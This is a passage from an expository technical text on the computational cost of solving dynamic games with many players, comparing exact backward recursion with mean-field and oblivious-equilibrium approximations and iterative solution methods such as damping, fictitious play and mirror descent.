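where $\rho$ is the discount rate and $\phi$ is the total rate at which firms change state. More firms mean more frequent changes, which push the factor towards 1. If 14 firms each change state once per unit of time on average, it is about 0.994.

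The measured increase in passes is smaller than this suggests. With nine firms, the discrete-time program needed 119 passes and the continuous-time program 404. The continuous-time count hardly rises after that, reaching 412 with 12 firms. The gap is wider when firms are patient. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a stricter stopping test, the counts for nine firms were 1,526 and 9,469. Once there are more than a few firms, the time saved on each pass far outweighs even a sixfold increase in passes. Neither program is guaranteed to converge, though both always did on this model.

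More seriously, changing the timing changes the game. In a two-firm version with 18 quality levels, a firm at level 1 facing a rival at level 9 is worth 0.43 in discrete time and 16.44 in continuous time. Quality can rise by only one level per period, so the weaker firm needs at least eight periods to catch up in discrete time but may climb faster in continuous time. A firm at level 4 with a rival at level 1 invests 4.16 in discrete time but only 2.94 in continuous time, where its lead is less secure.

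These differences are large partly because the periods are long. At a real interest rate of 2 percent, a discount factor of 0.925 corresponds to a period of almost four years. Economists often choose such low discount factors because higher ones slow the computation down. If firms can respond within months, the continuous-time model is probably more realistic than the discrete-time one, and it also takes less computation. If decisions come at fixed dates, as when car makers launch new models each autumn, discrete time is the better choice despite the extra computation.

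An algorithm by Pakes and McGuire saves work in another way, by concentrating on the states that keep recurring in equilibrium play and estimating the averages from random draws. According to Doraszelski and Judd, it halves the running time with six firms, and its designers project a 250-fold gain with ten, where only 0.4 percent of the states keep recurring. The continuous-time program is 12 times faster than the discrete-time one with six firms and 524 times faster with ten, and it solves for every state. The states that the Pakes-McGuire algorithm skips can matter, for example if a change in competition policy starts the industry from a state that play under the new rules would seldom reach.

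### Why the cost is normally linear in the horizon

If the states, the players and the possible moves stay the same, every period has a table of the same size. Let $W$ be the work needed to fill it in, including the search for fixed points. The whole recursion then costs

$$T\times W.$$

A 100-period version of the upgrade game has six entries per period and 600 in all. With 100 other players and five states, 100 periods require 2.3 billion entries. That is a great deal of work, but the size comes from $W$, and a further 100 periods would only double it. (How hard a single fixed point can be in the worst case is a separate matter, which affects $W$.)

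Kearns, Mansour and Singh (2013), in *Fast Planning in Stochastic Games*, establish the same result for games in general. The running time of their backward recursion is linear in the horizon and quadratic in the number of states of the whole game, because each state may lead to any other. When each state leads to only a few others, the work per period is proportional to the number of states, which is the rate Weintraub and colleagues give for industry models. Kearns and colleagues write their algorithm for two players. They note that more players add a factor exponential in the number of players unless the game has some special structure, which interchangeable players provide.

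Games without a last period behave similarly. With a discount factor $\beta$, payoffs much more than $1/(1-\beta)$ periods away have little effect, so $1/(1-\beta)$ serves as an effective horizon. Raising $\beta$ from 0.925 to 0.995 lengthens it from about 13 periods to 200, a factor of 15. In Doraszelski and Judd's discrete-time model with three firms, the same change raised the number of passes from 118 to 1,543, a factor of 13.

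The horizon can mean a game's total duration or its number of periods, and the two may not grow in proportion. Höfer and colleagues' condition for a unique equilibrium requires shorter periods when the game lasts longer. Under that condition, the number of periods grows polynomially, in proportion to $S(1+S)$, where $S$ is the total duration, so doubling the duration of a long game almost quadruples the number of periods.

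The work grows exponentially in $T$ only if some quantity multiplies from one period to the next, and with a fixed table none does. A claim of exponential growth therefore requires one of three further assumptions: the set of states grows, the computation tracks different histories separately, or it searches for every equilibrium.

### When the set of states grows with time

Suppose New in the upgrade game is only the first of many versions, and a player can advance by at most one version per period. After $T$ periods, a player may have made anything from 0 to $T$ upgrades, so there are $T+1$ possible states. Other accumulating quantities work the same way, such as a stock of capital or the stage a research project has reached. Setting $d=T+1$ in the formula gives

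$$\binom{N+T}{T}=\prod_{i=1}^{T}\frac{N+i}{i}=\prod_{i=1}^{T}\Big(1+\frac{N}{i}\Big).$$

Each factor is at least 2 as long as $i$ is no larger than $N$, so the number of count vectors is at least $2^T$ for every horizon $T$ up to $N$ periods. The number grows much faster at first because the early factors are far larger than 2. With 100 other players, there are 96,560,646 vectors after five periods and about $4.7\times10^{13}$ after ten. Including the tables for all earlier periods raises the ten-period total by only about a tenth.

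The argument fails once $T$ exceeds $N$, because the later factors are below 2. For a fixed number of players, the same quantity can be written as

$$\binom{N+T}{N}=\prod_{j=1}^{N}\frac{T+j}{j},$$

which is a polynomial in $T$ of degree $N$. In the three-player game, where $N=2$, it equals $(T+1)(T+2)/2$, and even 100 periods give only 5,151 vectors. With 100 other players, the polynomial has degree 100, and doubling an already long horizon multiplies the count by something close to $10^{30}$. This is of little comfort to anyone who has to compute it. Strictly speaking, though, the growth is exponential only over horizons no longer than the number of other players, or when the population grows at least in proportion to the horizon.

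The accumulating quantity must also differ between players. The date is the same for everyone, so it adds only one table per period. Age works like the date if all players enter together, but it multiplies the number of count vectors if players of different ages mix. And the quantity must not reach an upper limit within the horizon. In a quality ladder with nine levels, the set of states stops growing once enough periods have passed for firms to reach the top, and each later period adds the same amount of work.

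### When histories stay separate

A different change to the upgrade game lets players return from New to Old. There are six combinations of own state and count vector, and if all moves have probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, each can be followed by any of the six. Over ten periods, the tagged player could see $6^{10}$, or about 60 million, different sequences of these combinations. A strategy that may respond to the whole sequence needs an action for each one, whereas a Markov strategy needs at most six actions for any given period.

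Separate histories do not always multiply this fast. In the original game, moves are permanent, so a player's history is just the period in which it moved, if it moved at all. Three players then have at most $(T+1)^3$ joint histories, and growth can be exponential only if play can keep branching.

An algorithm can run into the same growth even when it is looking for a Markov strategy. If it expands a tree of possible futures and solves every branch separately, it will solve the same situation again each time a different path leads there. Iskhakov, Rust and Schjerning (2015), in *Recursive Lexicographical Search*, distinguish the classical form of backward induction, which works on the game tree, from their own method, which works on a graph of the game's states. In the graph each state appears once, however many paths lead to it. The backward recursion over count vectors has the same advantage.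 (Common shocks can create trees in mean-field models too, since the population's path then depends on the sequence of shocks.)

It can make sense to accept the tree when the game has an enormous or infinite number of states, because a full table is then impossible. For this case, Kearns and colleagues propose a second algorithm, which computes what to do only in the players' current state. For each pair of actions, it samples $m$ possible next states from a simulator, solves the shorter game from each in the same way, and averages the results. It then picks an equilibrium of the resulting one-period game. Ignoring the branching over actions, the tree has size $m^T$, but the $m$ needed for a given accuracy does not depend on the number of states.

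Whether this method saves work depends on the horizon. With $m=10$, a five-period tree has size 100,000, far below the $4.3\times10^{12}$ count vectors for 100 other players and ten states. By 13 periods, the tree is larger than the list of vectors. This comparison is rough, because a useful guarantee may require a much larger sample. The players must also use the same random draws, because a small change in estimated payoffs can lead to a quite different equilibrium. Kearns and colleagues are describing this algorithm when they write that running time is exponential in the horizon, which is the tradeoff for avoiding the table. The running time of their backward recursion for the same games is linear in the horizon.

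### When the computation looks for every equilibrium

Two drivers meet on a narrow road once a day, and each must choose a side. The one-day game has three equilibria: both keep left, both keep right, or each chooses at random with equal probability. Only the date changes from one day to the next. Over $T$ days, the drivers can play any of the three equilibria on each day, so the whole game has $3^T$ equilibria, or 59,049 for ten days.

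Finding one equilibrium is easy. Kearns and colleagues use a Nash selection function, a fixed rule that picks one equilibrium of any one-period game. Applying any such rule at every step of the backward recursion produces an equilibrium of the whole game. The work remains linear in $T$ because the recursion keeps only one equilibrium at each step. Listing all the equilibria requires working through every combination of one-period equilibria across the steps.

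The number of combinations grows faster still when several situations have more than one solution. If each of six situations had three solutions in each of ten periods, there would be $3^{60}$ combinations, or about $4\times10^{28}$. Real games are less regular, because the equilibrium chosen for a later period changes the values in earlier periods and may therefore change the number of solutions there.

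Iskhakov and colleagues show how large the numbers become in a model where two firms compete on price and each can pay to adopt the best available technology, whose production cost can only fall over time. Because costs never rise, the method can start from the lowest costs and work backward, even though the game has no last period. It finds one equilibrium in as many steps as there are stages. To find the rest, it treats each combination of choices as a number with one digit per choice, and goes through all the numbers that correspond to equilibria. The number of values a digit can take depends on the choices made at later stages.

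When the firms move simultaneously, each stage has one, three or five equilibria. Even with a fairly coarse list of possible costs, the whole game has hundreds of millions of equilibria, and the two firms follow different strategies in the vast majority of them. The running time is linear in the number of equilibria, but that number grows exponentially with the number of possible costs. It also grows exponentially with the horizon, because the date in a finite game, like the costs, moves in only one direction, so each period can serve as a stage.

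An economist predicting the effect of a subsidy may reach different conclusions from different equilibria, so it can be useful to list them all. A program that finds only one has in effect chosen it, and Iskhakov and colleagues argue that this choice should rest on economic principles rather than on an accident of the algorithm. But listing every equilibrium takes exponential time with any method, because the list itself is exponentially long.

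This explosion occurs only when a step backward can have several solutions. Iskhakov and colleagues find a single equilibrium in their model when the firms take turns and the technology is certain to improve every period. They have also found all the equilibria of alternating-move games with several million states. In a population game with short enough periods, or in continuous time with smoothly adjustable rates, each step backward has one solution. Finding every equilibrium then takes no more work than finding one, and the work grows linearly with the horizon.

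## The mean-field reduction: one population path instead of all count vectors

The exact method requires a lot of computation because its table must cover every count vector that could arise. *Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players* (2010) attributes the difficulty to forecasting, since each player has to track the entire population and predict exactly how it will evolve. The mean-field reduction makes that forecast easy by replacing the finite population with an infinite one, whose distribution follows a single predictable path. The tagged player then needs a strategy only for its own states along that path.

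### Why the population becomes predictable

The reduction relies on two assumptions. The first is that players' independent randomness averages out. Suppose each of $N$ players moves with probability 1/4, independently of the rest. The share that moves is 1/4 on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3/(16N)}$. That is 31 percentage points with two players, 4.3 with 100 and 0.43 with 10,000. With infinitely many players, the share is exactly 1/4. So if everyone's probabilities are known, next period's distribution is known too, and by the same reasoning so is the distribution in every later period.

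The mean-field reduction depends on independence across players. *Mean Field Equilibrium* (Light and Weintraub, 2020) assumes that, given everything that has happened so far, the players' next states are independent of one another. This rules out common shocks, such as a recession that hits every firm at once, whose effects would not average out however many firms there were.

The other assumption is that no single player moves the distribution. In a game with $N$ other players, one player's move changes the shares the others see by $1/N$, and they may react. With infinitely many players, the change is zero, so there is nothing to react to. In the routing game of Cabannes and colleagues, a driver in the finite game adds to the traffic on the chosen road, but in the mean-field version the other drivers' strategy alone determines the traffic. The tagged player can therefore take the population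 path as given.

This assumption can remove real motives. Light and Weintraub describe an industry in which firms invest in capacity and then choose how much to produce. A firm in a small industry may hold back output to keep the price up. In their limiting model, each firm takes total output as given, so it has no reason to hold back and produces at full capacity.

### The forward-backward system

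Let $z_t(x)$ be the share of players in state $x$ in period $t$, and let $p(y\mid x,a,z)$ be the probability that a player in state $x$ who takes action $a$ is in state $y$ next period when the population distribution is $z$. Take some population path $z_1,\dots,z_{T+1}$ as given. The tagged player's value function then satisfies the backward equation

$$v(t,x)=\max_a\Big\{r(x,z_t,a)+\sum_y p(y\mid x,a,z_t)\,v(t+1,y)\Big\},\qquad v(T+1,x)=g(x,z_{T+1}).$$

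Let $\alpha(a\mid t,x)$ be the probability that a player in state $x$ takes action $a$ in period $t$. If everyone uses this strategy, the population follows the forward equation

$$z_{t+1}(y)=\sum_x z_t(x)\sum_a \alpha(a\mid t,x)\,p(y\mid x,a,z_t),$$

starting from the known initial distribution $z_1$. The share in each state next period is simply the sum of the flows into it.

A mean-field equilibrium is a strategy and a path that meet two conditions. The strategy uses only actions that attain the maximum in the backward equation, and the forward equation produces that path from the strategy. *Learning in Mean Field Games* (Laurière, Perrin and colleagues, 2024) states these as a best-response condition and a condition on the sequence of distributions.

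The equations are hard to solve together because they start at opposite ends of the horizon. The backward equation starts from the final payoff, which depends on the final distribution, while the forward equation starts from the initial distribution and requires a strategy for every period. Gomes, Mohr and Souza (2009), in *Discrete mean field games*, call this an initial-terminal value problem. In one round, called a sweep, a computer can guess a path, solve backward for the best strategy, and then solve forward for the path that this strategy produces.

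In the upgrade game, suppose we guess that nobody ever moves. The reward for being in New is then 1. A player still in Old in the second period should move with probability 1/2, for an expected payoff of 1/4. In the first period, a move is worth $1-1/4$, so the best probability of moving is 3/8. But if everyone does this, 37.5 percent of players are in New after the first period and about 69 percent after the second. The reward is then only 0.31, so the guess was wrong and the sweep has not found an equilibrium.

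The exact method has to find a fixed point in every period. Here, once the path is given, each backward step is a single maximisation. The whole game has one fixed point left to find, which is the path itself. (Gomes, Mohr and Souza also allow a player's cost to depend on what others choose in the same period. In that case each backward step requires a fixed point too, though a much smaller one, with one list of probabilities for each state.)

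An equilibrium path exists under mild conditions. Gomes and colleagues prove this in continuous time by showing that a sweep leaves some path unchanged. A small change in the guessed path causes only small changes in the values, the best strategy and the resulting path. Players' switching rates are also bounded, which limits how fast any resulting path can change. These two facts let them apply a fixed-point theorem. Höfer and colleagues prove existence in discrete time, from any initial distribution.

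The continuous-time system consists of $d$ differential equations for the values and $d$ for the shares:

$$-\frac{dv}{dt}(t,x)=\max_a\Big\{r(x,z_t,a)+\sum_{y\neq x}a_y\big[v(t,y)-v(t,x)\big]\Big\},$$
$$\frac{dz_t}{dt}(y)=\sum_{x\neq y}\big[z_t(x)\,\alpha_y(t,x)-z_t(y)\,\alpha_x(t,y)\big].$$

The right-hand side of the first equation matches the first line of the exact Hamilton-Jacobi equation. The second line, which covers the other players' moves, drops out because no single one of those moves matters and the population path already includes their combined effect.

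### Values off the path

The exact table gives a value $v(t,x,n)$ for every count vector. The mean-field solution gives only $v(t,x)$, the value at the distribution the population has in period $t$. It doesn't specify what players should do at any other distribution. If half the firms in an industry unexpectedly closed, the remaining firms would need a new solution starting from the new distribution.

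Solving for a function $V(t,x,z)$ at every distribution $z$ keeps these values. The function satisfies the master equation, the mean-field counterpart of the exact recursion. Höfer and colleagues show that a solution to this equation contains an equilibrium path from every starting point, with $v(t,x)=V(t,x,z_t)$ along each path. But this approach loses most of the reduction's saving in computation, which comes from solving along only one path. With ten states, there are about $4.3\times10^{12}$ distributions whose shares are whole percentages, exactly the number of count vectors for 100 other players.

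Following only one population path also excludes some kinds of behaviour. Tacit collusion, for example, relies on firms threatening to expand if any one of them does. In the limit, nobody can detect one firm's expansion from the distribution, so the threat does not deter it. Weintraub and colleagues therefore suggest that their version of the reduction can be understood as selecting the non-collusive equilibria. This suits predictions for a competitive industry but makes the method unsuitable for studying cartels.

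### The cost of a sweep

Each backward step considers $d$ states and $A$ actions, and for each combination it sums over $d$ possible next states. That makes $d^2A$ multiplications per period. The forward step needs at most about as many. A sweep over $T$ periods therefore takes on the order of

$$T\,d^2A$$

operations. It stores about $Td$ values, and as many shares and actions. The number of players does not appear in either figure.

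The table below compares one sweep with the exact method for 100 other players, in a game with ten states, 100 periods and five actions. It assumes eight bytes per number and a billion operations per second.

| | Exact method | One sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Values to compute | $4.3\times10^{15}$ | 1,000 |
| Storage | 34 million gigabytes | 24 kilobytes |
| Time | 49 days to write each value once | about 0.1 milliseconds |

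The time given for the exact method excludes all averaging and the search for fixed points. Increasing the number of other players to 10,000 raises the number of count vectors from $4.3\times10^{12}$ to about $2.8\times10^{30}$, but the mean-field sweep takes exactly as long as before.

Cabannes and colleagues observed the same independence in practice. They timed ten iterations of a mean-field algorithm and ten of a general algorithm for finite games while increasing the number of vehicles. The mean-field algorithm's running time stayed constant, while the general algorithm's grew exponentially. The comparison overstates the mean-field algorithm's advantage because the general algorithm does not use the fact that vehicles are interchangeable.

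They also suggest that the mean-field approach is worthwhile when there are fewer possible states than players. This condition makes sense if the alternative is to simulate every vehicle, since a list of shares is then shorter than a list of vehicles. It is too strict if the alternative is the exact table, which has at least $d$ count vectors per period even with a single opponent. A sweep takes less computation than the exact method in a small game too, but its answer may be less accurate.

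Solving the game may take many sweeps. *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* (2024) proves that finding an equilibrium path can be as hard as finding an equilibrium of a general game. Still, a program could run a thousand sweeps of the example above in about a tenth of a second.

### Classes add instead of multiplying

With several classes, each class has its own value function, strategy and path. *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games beyond Perfect Homogeneity* (2025) defines an equilibrium as a collection of such pairs, one strategy and one distribution for each class. A player's payoff may depend on the paths of all the classes, but those paths are given during the backward pass, so the program can solve for one class at a time. If class $c$ has $d_c$ states and $A_c$ actions, the cost of a sweep is of order

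$$T\sum_c d_c^2A_c.$$

With several classes of players, the exact method has to cover every combination of the classes' count vectors, so the numbers of vectors multiply. The mean-field reduction has one distribution per class in each period, and therefore only one combination. If the 100 other players in the example fall into four classes of 25, each with ten states, the number of count vectors rises from $4.3\times10^{12}$ to about $7.6\times10^{30}$, while a mean-field sweep takes four times as long.

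A modeller can also include the class in each player's state (see the *Overview*). This creates impossible count vectors in the exact method, but a mean-field sweep never visits them. However, four classes of ten states become one class of 40, and $40^2$ is four times as large as $4\times10^2$. A program can avoid the extra work by skipping moves between classes, which have probability zero.

A program can save further work when transition probabilities do not depend on the population distributions, as *Beyond Nominal Equilibria* (2026) assumes for games between several large populations. It can then compute these probabilities once and reuse them in every sweep. This works for the upgrade game, since a player who chooses probability $a$ moves with probability $a$ regardless of what the others do. The assumption fails for road traffic, where a driver's travel time depends on how many others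 are on the road.

### When a sweep costs more than linearly

The cost of a sweep is linear in the horizon only if the set of states stays fixed. Take the version of the upgrade game in which a player can advance by one version per period. In period $t$, a player may have made anything from 0 to $t-1$ upgrades, so there are $t$ possible states, each leading to two others. The number of combinations over the whole game is

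$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}2t=T(T+1),$$

which must be multiplied by the number of actions. Doubling a long horizon therefore makes a sweep about four times as expensive. If players could jump to any version that exists by the next period, the number of possible moves would grow as $t^2$ and the cost of a sweep as $T^3$.

A mean-field sweep over 100 periods still covers only 10,100 combinations of state and next state, whereas the exact table for this game with 100 other players exceeds $10^{13}$ count vectors within ten periods.

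In the routing game, too, a longer horizon can add states as well as periods, because a driver's state includes the time left on the current road, which could in principle be anything up to the whole horizon. On the Sioux Falls network, 76 links, 100 time steps and two destinations allow about 15,200 combinations, slightly more than the 14,000 vehicles in the experiment. Many of these combinations never arise, since a typical trip takes about 27 of the 50 time units, but the number of states still grows with the horizon if the program keeps them all.

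The reduction also doesn't shrink the number of states each player can be in. A firm described by five quantities, each with ten levels, has 100,000 possible states. If each state could lead to any other, the calculation for one action in one period would require ten billion multiplications. Laurière and colleagues note that conventional numerical methods work very well when a player's state has few dimensions but generally fail when it has many. This is one reason researchers have turned to neural networks and reinforcement learning.

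### The upgrade game with infinitely many players

In the limit of the upgrade game, a share $b$ of players moves to New in the first period. A player still in Old then moves with probability $a$ in the second, so the final share in New is $b+(1-b)a$. The reward for being there is 1 minus this share, or $(1-b)(1-a)$. The best probability is half of that:

$$a=\frac{(1-b)(1-a)}{2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad a=\frac{1-b}{3-b}.$$

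At the start of the second period, being in New is worth $2a$ and being in Old is worth $a^2$. The best probability in the first period is half the difference:

$$b=a-\frac{a^2}{2}.$$

These two equations have the solution $b\approx0.238$ and $a\approx0.276$. About 45 percent of players end up in New, and each player's expected payoff is 0.133. In the exact game with three players, the first-period probability is 0.273 and the expected payoff is 0.149.

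The gap comes mainly from deterrence. To see this, let $m$ be the share of the other players who are in New when the second period starts. The mean-field formulas above work for any $m$ in place of $b$, so they can be compared with the exact solution at the three values that are possible in the three-player game:

| Share of others in New | Probability of moving, if in Old (both games) | Value in Old (both games) | Value in New, three players | Value in New, mean-field |
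|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 4/5 | 2/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/5 | 1/25 | 1/2 | 2/5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two games differ only in the value of being in New. In the mean-field limit, other players do not respond to one extra player there, so moving early deters no one and is worth less than in the finite game.

It is possible to separate this effect from the effect of averaging. Keep the three-player game's random counts, but use the mean-field values in the last column, as if the others ignored the tagged player's move. The first-period probability satisfies

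$$2b=\tfrac59(1-b)^2+\tfrac{9}{25}\,2b(1-b),$$

which gives $b\approx0.229$. Removing deterrence therefore lowers the probability from 0.273 to 0.229. Replacing the random counts with a predictable path then raises it slightly, to 0.238. This happens because the gain from being in New falls faster and faster as more of the others get there first. A player who doesn't know how many will do so expects a smaller gain than one who is certain to face the average.

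With only two opponents, neither assumption is close to true, so a gap of this size is unsurprising. The two errors partly cancel here, so a small total error does not necessarily mean that both assumptions hold. In another game, the errors could reinforce each other.

### Oblivious equilibrium

Many economic models have no last period, and economists often want to know what an industry looks like in the long run, so they can replace the path with a single distribution that stays the same from period to period. Firms still move between states, enter and leave, but the flows into each state balance the flows out. In the version that Light and Weintraub use, each player maximises its discounted payoff assuming the distribution is fixed, and the resulting behaviour keeps it fixed. The starting distribution is therefore part of the solution rather than an input.

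Weintraub and colleagues developed oblivious equilibrium, a closely related concept for industries with a finite number of firms. Each firm decides how much to invest and when to leave based on its own quality level and the long-run average number of competitors at each level.

To compute that average, they let $\lambda$ be the expected number of firms that enter per period, all at quality level $x_e$. Let $P^k(x_e,x)$ be the probability that a firm is still in the industry and at level $x$ after $k$ periods. The long-run average number of firms at level $x$ is then

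$$\tilde s(x)=\lambda\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}P^k(x_e,x).$$

The sum is the expected number of periods a firm spends at level $x$ during its lifetime. For example, if two firms enter per period and each spends three periods at level 5 on average, there are six firms at level 5 on average.

An oblivious equilibrium is a strategy and an entry rate that satisfy two conditions. First, the strategy must maximise a firm's expected discounted profit if the industry always stays at $\tilde s$, the average industry state that this same strategy and entry rate produce. Second, the value of entering must equal the entry cost, or can be lower if no firms enter.

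The number of firms at each level fluctuates around its average. Weintraub and colleagues show that, in the long run, it follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. If the average is six firms, the standard deviation is about 2.4, so a firm that ignores the actual number may misjudge the competition badly. If the average is 600, the standard deviation is about 24, or 4 percent of the average. Whether ignoring such fluctuations is nearly optimal also depends on how much a few large firms affect everyone's profits.

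In the example of 20 firms and 40 quality levels, an oblivious strategy needs only 40 investment levels and 40 exit thresholds, while the exact method needs millions of gigabytes of data. Weintraub and colleagues mention that the economist Xu used this approach to study research and development in the Korean electric motor industry, which would have been impossible with exact equilibria.

They also argue that oblivious strategies may describe some firms better than exact ones do. Watching every competitor is costly, and a firm that would gain little from it may be better off not doing it. This is plausible for a restaurant in a large city, but less so for an aircraft manufacturer with one main rival, since it surely knows what that rival is building.

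Oblivious equilibrium keeps more strategic detail than a model with infinitely many firms. It simplifies investment, entry and exit, but firms can still have market power when they set prices, because the profit function can come from a pricing game among a finite number of firms. Weintraub and colleagues wanted to match data on real industries, including the leading firms' market shares, which would all be zero if there were infinitely many firms.

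The stationary version is also a good approximation to the middle of a long game with a fixed end. Gomes and colleagues proved in 2009 that, halfway through the game, the distribution and the differences between the states' values approach a stationary solution exponentially fast as the game gets longer. The proof requires several conditions, one of which holds, for example, when states become worse for players as they become more crowded. The initial distribution still matters near the start, so an economist who wants to know how an industry will adjust in the first few years after a new subsidy needs the whole path.

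## Finding the population path: how many sweeps are needed

A single sweep takes little computation, so the computing time for a mean-field game depends mainly on how many sweeps it takes to find a population path that reproduces itself. A few dozen are enough in some games, but every known method may need an impractical number in others.

### Plain iteration

The simplest method uses the output of each sweep as the next guess. In the upgrade game, a path matters only through the final share in New, which sets the reward $R$ there. The best probabilities are $a=R/2$ in the second period and, as before, $b=a-a^2/2$ in the first. If everyone uses them, the reward turns out to be

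$$R'=(1-a)(1-b).$$

The first sweep, starting from a path with nobody in New, gave a first-period probability of 3/8, or 0.375. The next five gave 0.144, 0.296, 0.200, 0.262 and 0.222, and the values settle near 0.238. They alternate above and below it because players are more likely to enter New when they expect it to be empty than when they expect a crowd. Near the equilibrium, each sweep reverses the sign of the error and shrinks it to about 64 percent of its previous size. It takes about 30 sweeps to bring the error in the final share below one millionth.

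Plain iteration works here because a sweep is a contraction near the equilibrium. This property is easily lost, for example if moving costs $a^2/4$ instead of $a^2$. If players then expect nobody in New, half of them move in the first period and the rest in the second. The next guess is therefore that everyone ends up in New, where the reward is 0, so nobody moves. This restores the first guess, and the iteration alternates between the two forever. The game has an equilibrium with about 73 percent of players in New, but plain iteration never gets near it from this start.

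Games with a finite list of actions are even worse, because a tiny change in the guess can make everyone switch actions. Suppose drivers choose once between two roads. The delay on road A equals the share of drivers on it, and the delay on road B equals its share plus 0.4. In equilibrium, 70 percent take A and both delays are 0.7. But unless a guess is exactly right, the best reply sends every driver to the same road, and the next sweep sends them all to the other. Laurière and colleagues cite a result by Cui and Koeppl that sweeps are usually not contractions.

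### Averaging past paths

An obvious remedy is to move only part of the way towards each new path. If $z^\ell$ is the current guess and $\hat z$ is the path that a sweep produces from it, the next guess is

$$z^{\ell+1}=(1-w)\,z^\ell+w\,\hat z,$$

where the weight $w$ is between 0 and 1. This is called damping. With $w=1/2$, the swings in the upgrade game largely cancel, and each sweep near the equilibrium leaves only 18 percent of the error. In the cheaper version, the guesses for the final share in New go from 0 to 0.5, 0.75, 0.719, 0.729 and 0.726, close to the equilibrium value of 0.727.

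No fixed weight suits every game. In the road example, each sweep damped with $w=1/2$ moves half the drivers on one road to the other, so the guesses never settle. Fictitious play instead uses a shrinking weight, $w=1/(\ell+1)$, where $\ell$ is the number of sweeps already in the average, so each guess is the plain average of all the paths produced so far. The table gives the first-period probability in the original upgrade game under each method.

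| Sweep | Plain iteration | Damping with $w=1/2$ | Fictitious play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.144 | 0.274 | 0.144 |
| 3 | 0.296 | 0.245 | 0.225 |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.239 | 0.232 |
| 5 | 0.262 | 0.238 | 0.235 |
| 6 | 0.222 | 0.238 | 0.236 |

Fictitious play also solves the road game, but more slowly than damping. If the first sweep sends everyone to A, the average share on A after each of the first seven sweeps is 1, 0.5, 0.667, 0.75, 0.6, 0.667 and 0.714. After $\ell$ sweeps, the average is within $0.7/\ell$ of the equilibrium share. Each extra decimal place of accuracy therefore takes ten times as many sweeps, whereas under a contraction it takes a fixed number of additional sweeps (about five for plain iteration in the upgrade game).

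The average path can be right even though no single sweep produces an equilibrium strategy. In the road game, every best reply is "all take A" or "all take B". Laurière and colleagues warn that anyone who wants the strategy as well as the path must find one that generates the average. When transitions do not depend on the population, this is straightforward. Let $z^j$ and $\alpha^j$ be the path and strategy from sweep $j$. The strategy

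$$\bar\alpha(a\mid t,x)=\frac{\sum_j z^j_t(x)\,\alpha^j(a\mid t,x)}{\sum_j z^j_t(x)}$$

weights each sweep by how many players it put in state $x$. After seven sweeps of the road game, it tells each driver to take A with probability 5/7.

### When crowding lowers payoffs

Fictitious play does not converge in every game. The usual condition for it is monotonicity, which Lasry and Lions introduced and which roughly means that players prefer to avoid crowds. Suppose the payoff in each period splits into a part $r(x,z)$ that depends on the population and a part that depends only on the player's own state and action. The game is monotone if, for any two population distributions $z$ and $z'$,

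$$\sum_x\big[r(x,z)-r(x,z')\big]\big[z(x)-z'(x)\big]\le 0,$$

and the same holds for the final payoff. On average, then, states that gain players become less attractive. In the upgrade game, the sum for the final payoff is minus the square of the difference between the two shares in New, so the condition holds. It fails in a game where players want to be with the majority.

If transitions do not depend on the population either, and the monotonicity inequality is strict whenever $z$ and $z'$ differ, there is at most one equilibrium path. Suppose there were two. Each equilibrium strategy does at least as well against its own path as the other strategy does. Adding these two inequalities cancels the parts of the payoff that do not depend on the population and leaves the sum above, added up over all periods, which must be at least zero. Monotonicity makes it at most zero, so it is exactly zero.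 Because the monotonicity inequality is strict, this is possible only if the two paths are the same.

The condition also explains the speed of fictitious play. Let $\phi$ be the exploitability of the average strategy, meaning the most that a single player could gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. If the number of sweeps $s$ is treated as continuous, averaging alone would make $\phi$ fall at rate $\phi/s$. The only other effect is the change in payoffs as the population shifts, which under monotonicity can only reduce $\phi$ further. Hence

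$$\frac{d\phi}{ds}\le-\frac{\phi}{s},$$

and $\phi$ falls at least as fast as $1/s$. Laurière and colleagues report the same rate for ordinary, discrete sweeps in some potential games, where the equilibrium solves a single optimisation problem.

Plain iteration can cycle even in monotone games, as it does in the cheaper upgrade game and the road game. The $1/s$ result also does not cover every game in which crowding is bad. In the routing model of Cabannes and colleagues, transitions depend on traffic, so the cancellation used in the argument fails.

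### Smoothing the strategy

Another approach is to stop players from switching abruptly. Entropy regularisation adds a bonus for randomising, equal to $\tau$ times the entropy $-\sum_a\alpha(a)\ln\alpha(a)$ of the player's action probabilities in each state and period. Let $Q(t,x,a)$ be the expected total payoff from taking action $a$ and behaving optimally afterwards. The best reply is then

$$\alpha(a\mid t,x)=\frac{e^{Q(t,x,a)/\tau}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(t,x,a')/\tau}}.$$

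Better actions are more likely, but no action has probability zero. In the backward pass, $\tau\ln\sum_a e^{Q(t,x,a)/\tau}$ replaces the maximum over actions. A change in the values then alters the action probabilities by an amount at most proportional to $1/\tau$, so a large enough $\tau$ can make a sweep a contraction. The squared cost in the upgrade game has a similar effect, which is why making it smaller stopped the iteration from converging.

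The price is that the method solves a slightly different game. In the road example, a sweep is guaranteed to be a contraction once $\tau$ exceeds 1/2. With $\tau=0.6$, plain iteration converges, but it puts 59 percent of drivers on A instead of 70. A driver who simply took A would save 0.09 on average. With $\tau=0.1$, the regularised equilibrium is much closer, at 66.6 percent, but near it each sweep magnifies errors more than fourfold. In general, a player in the regularised equilibrium can lose at most the whole entropy bonus, so its exploitability in the original game is no more than

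$$\tau\,T\ln A,$$

where $A$ is the number of actions. To keep this bound fixed as the horizon grows, $\tau$ must shrink like $1/T$, which makes convergence harder.

Mirror descent avoids the bias by letting the evidence for each action accumulate. It keeps a score $S(t,x,a)$ for every action and updates it after each sweep:

$$S^{\ell+1}(t,x,a)=S^\ell(t,x,a)+\eta\,Q^\ell(t,x,a),\qquad \alpha^{\ell+1}(a\mid t,x)\propto e^{S^{\ell+1}(t,x,a)}.$$

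Here $\eta$ is a step size and $Q^\ell$ is the value of each action if the player follows the current strategy afterwards. The backward pass only evaluates that strategy, so it needs no maximisation. Because the scores can grow without limit, the probability of a bad action can fall to zero. In the road game with $\eta=1$ and an even initial split, the share on A goes from 0.5 to 0.599, 0.646, 0.670, 0.683 and 0.691, approaching exactly 0.7.

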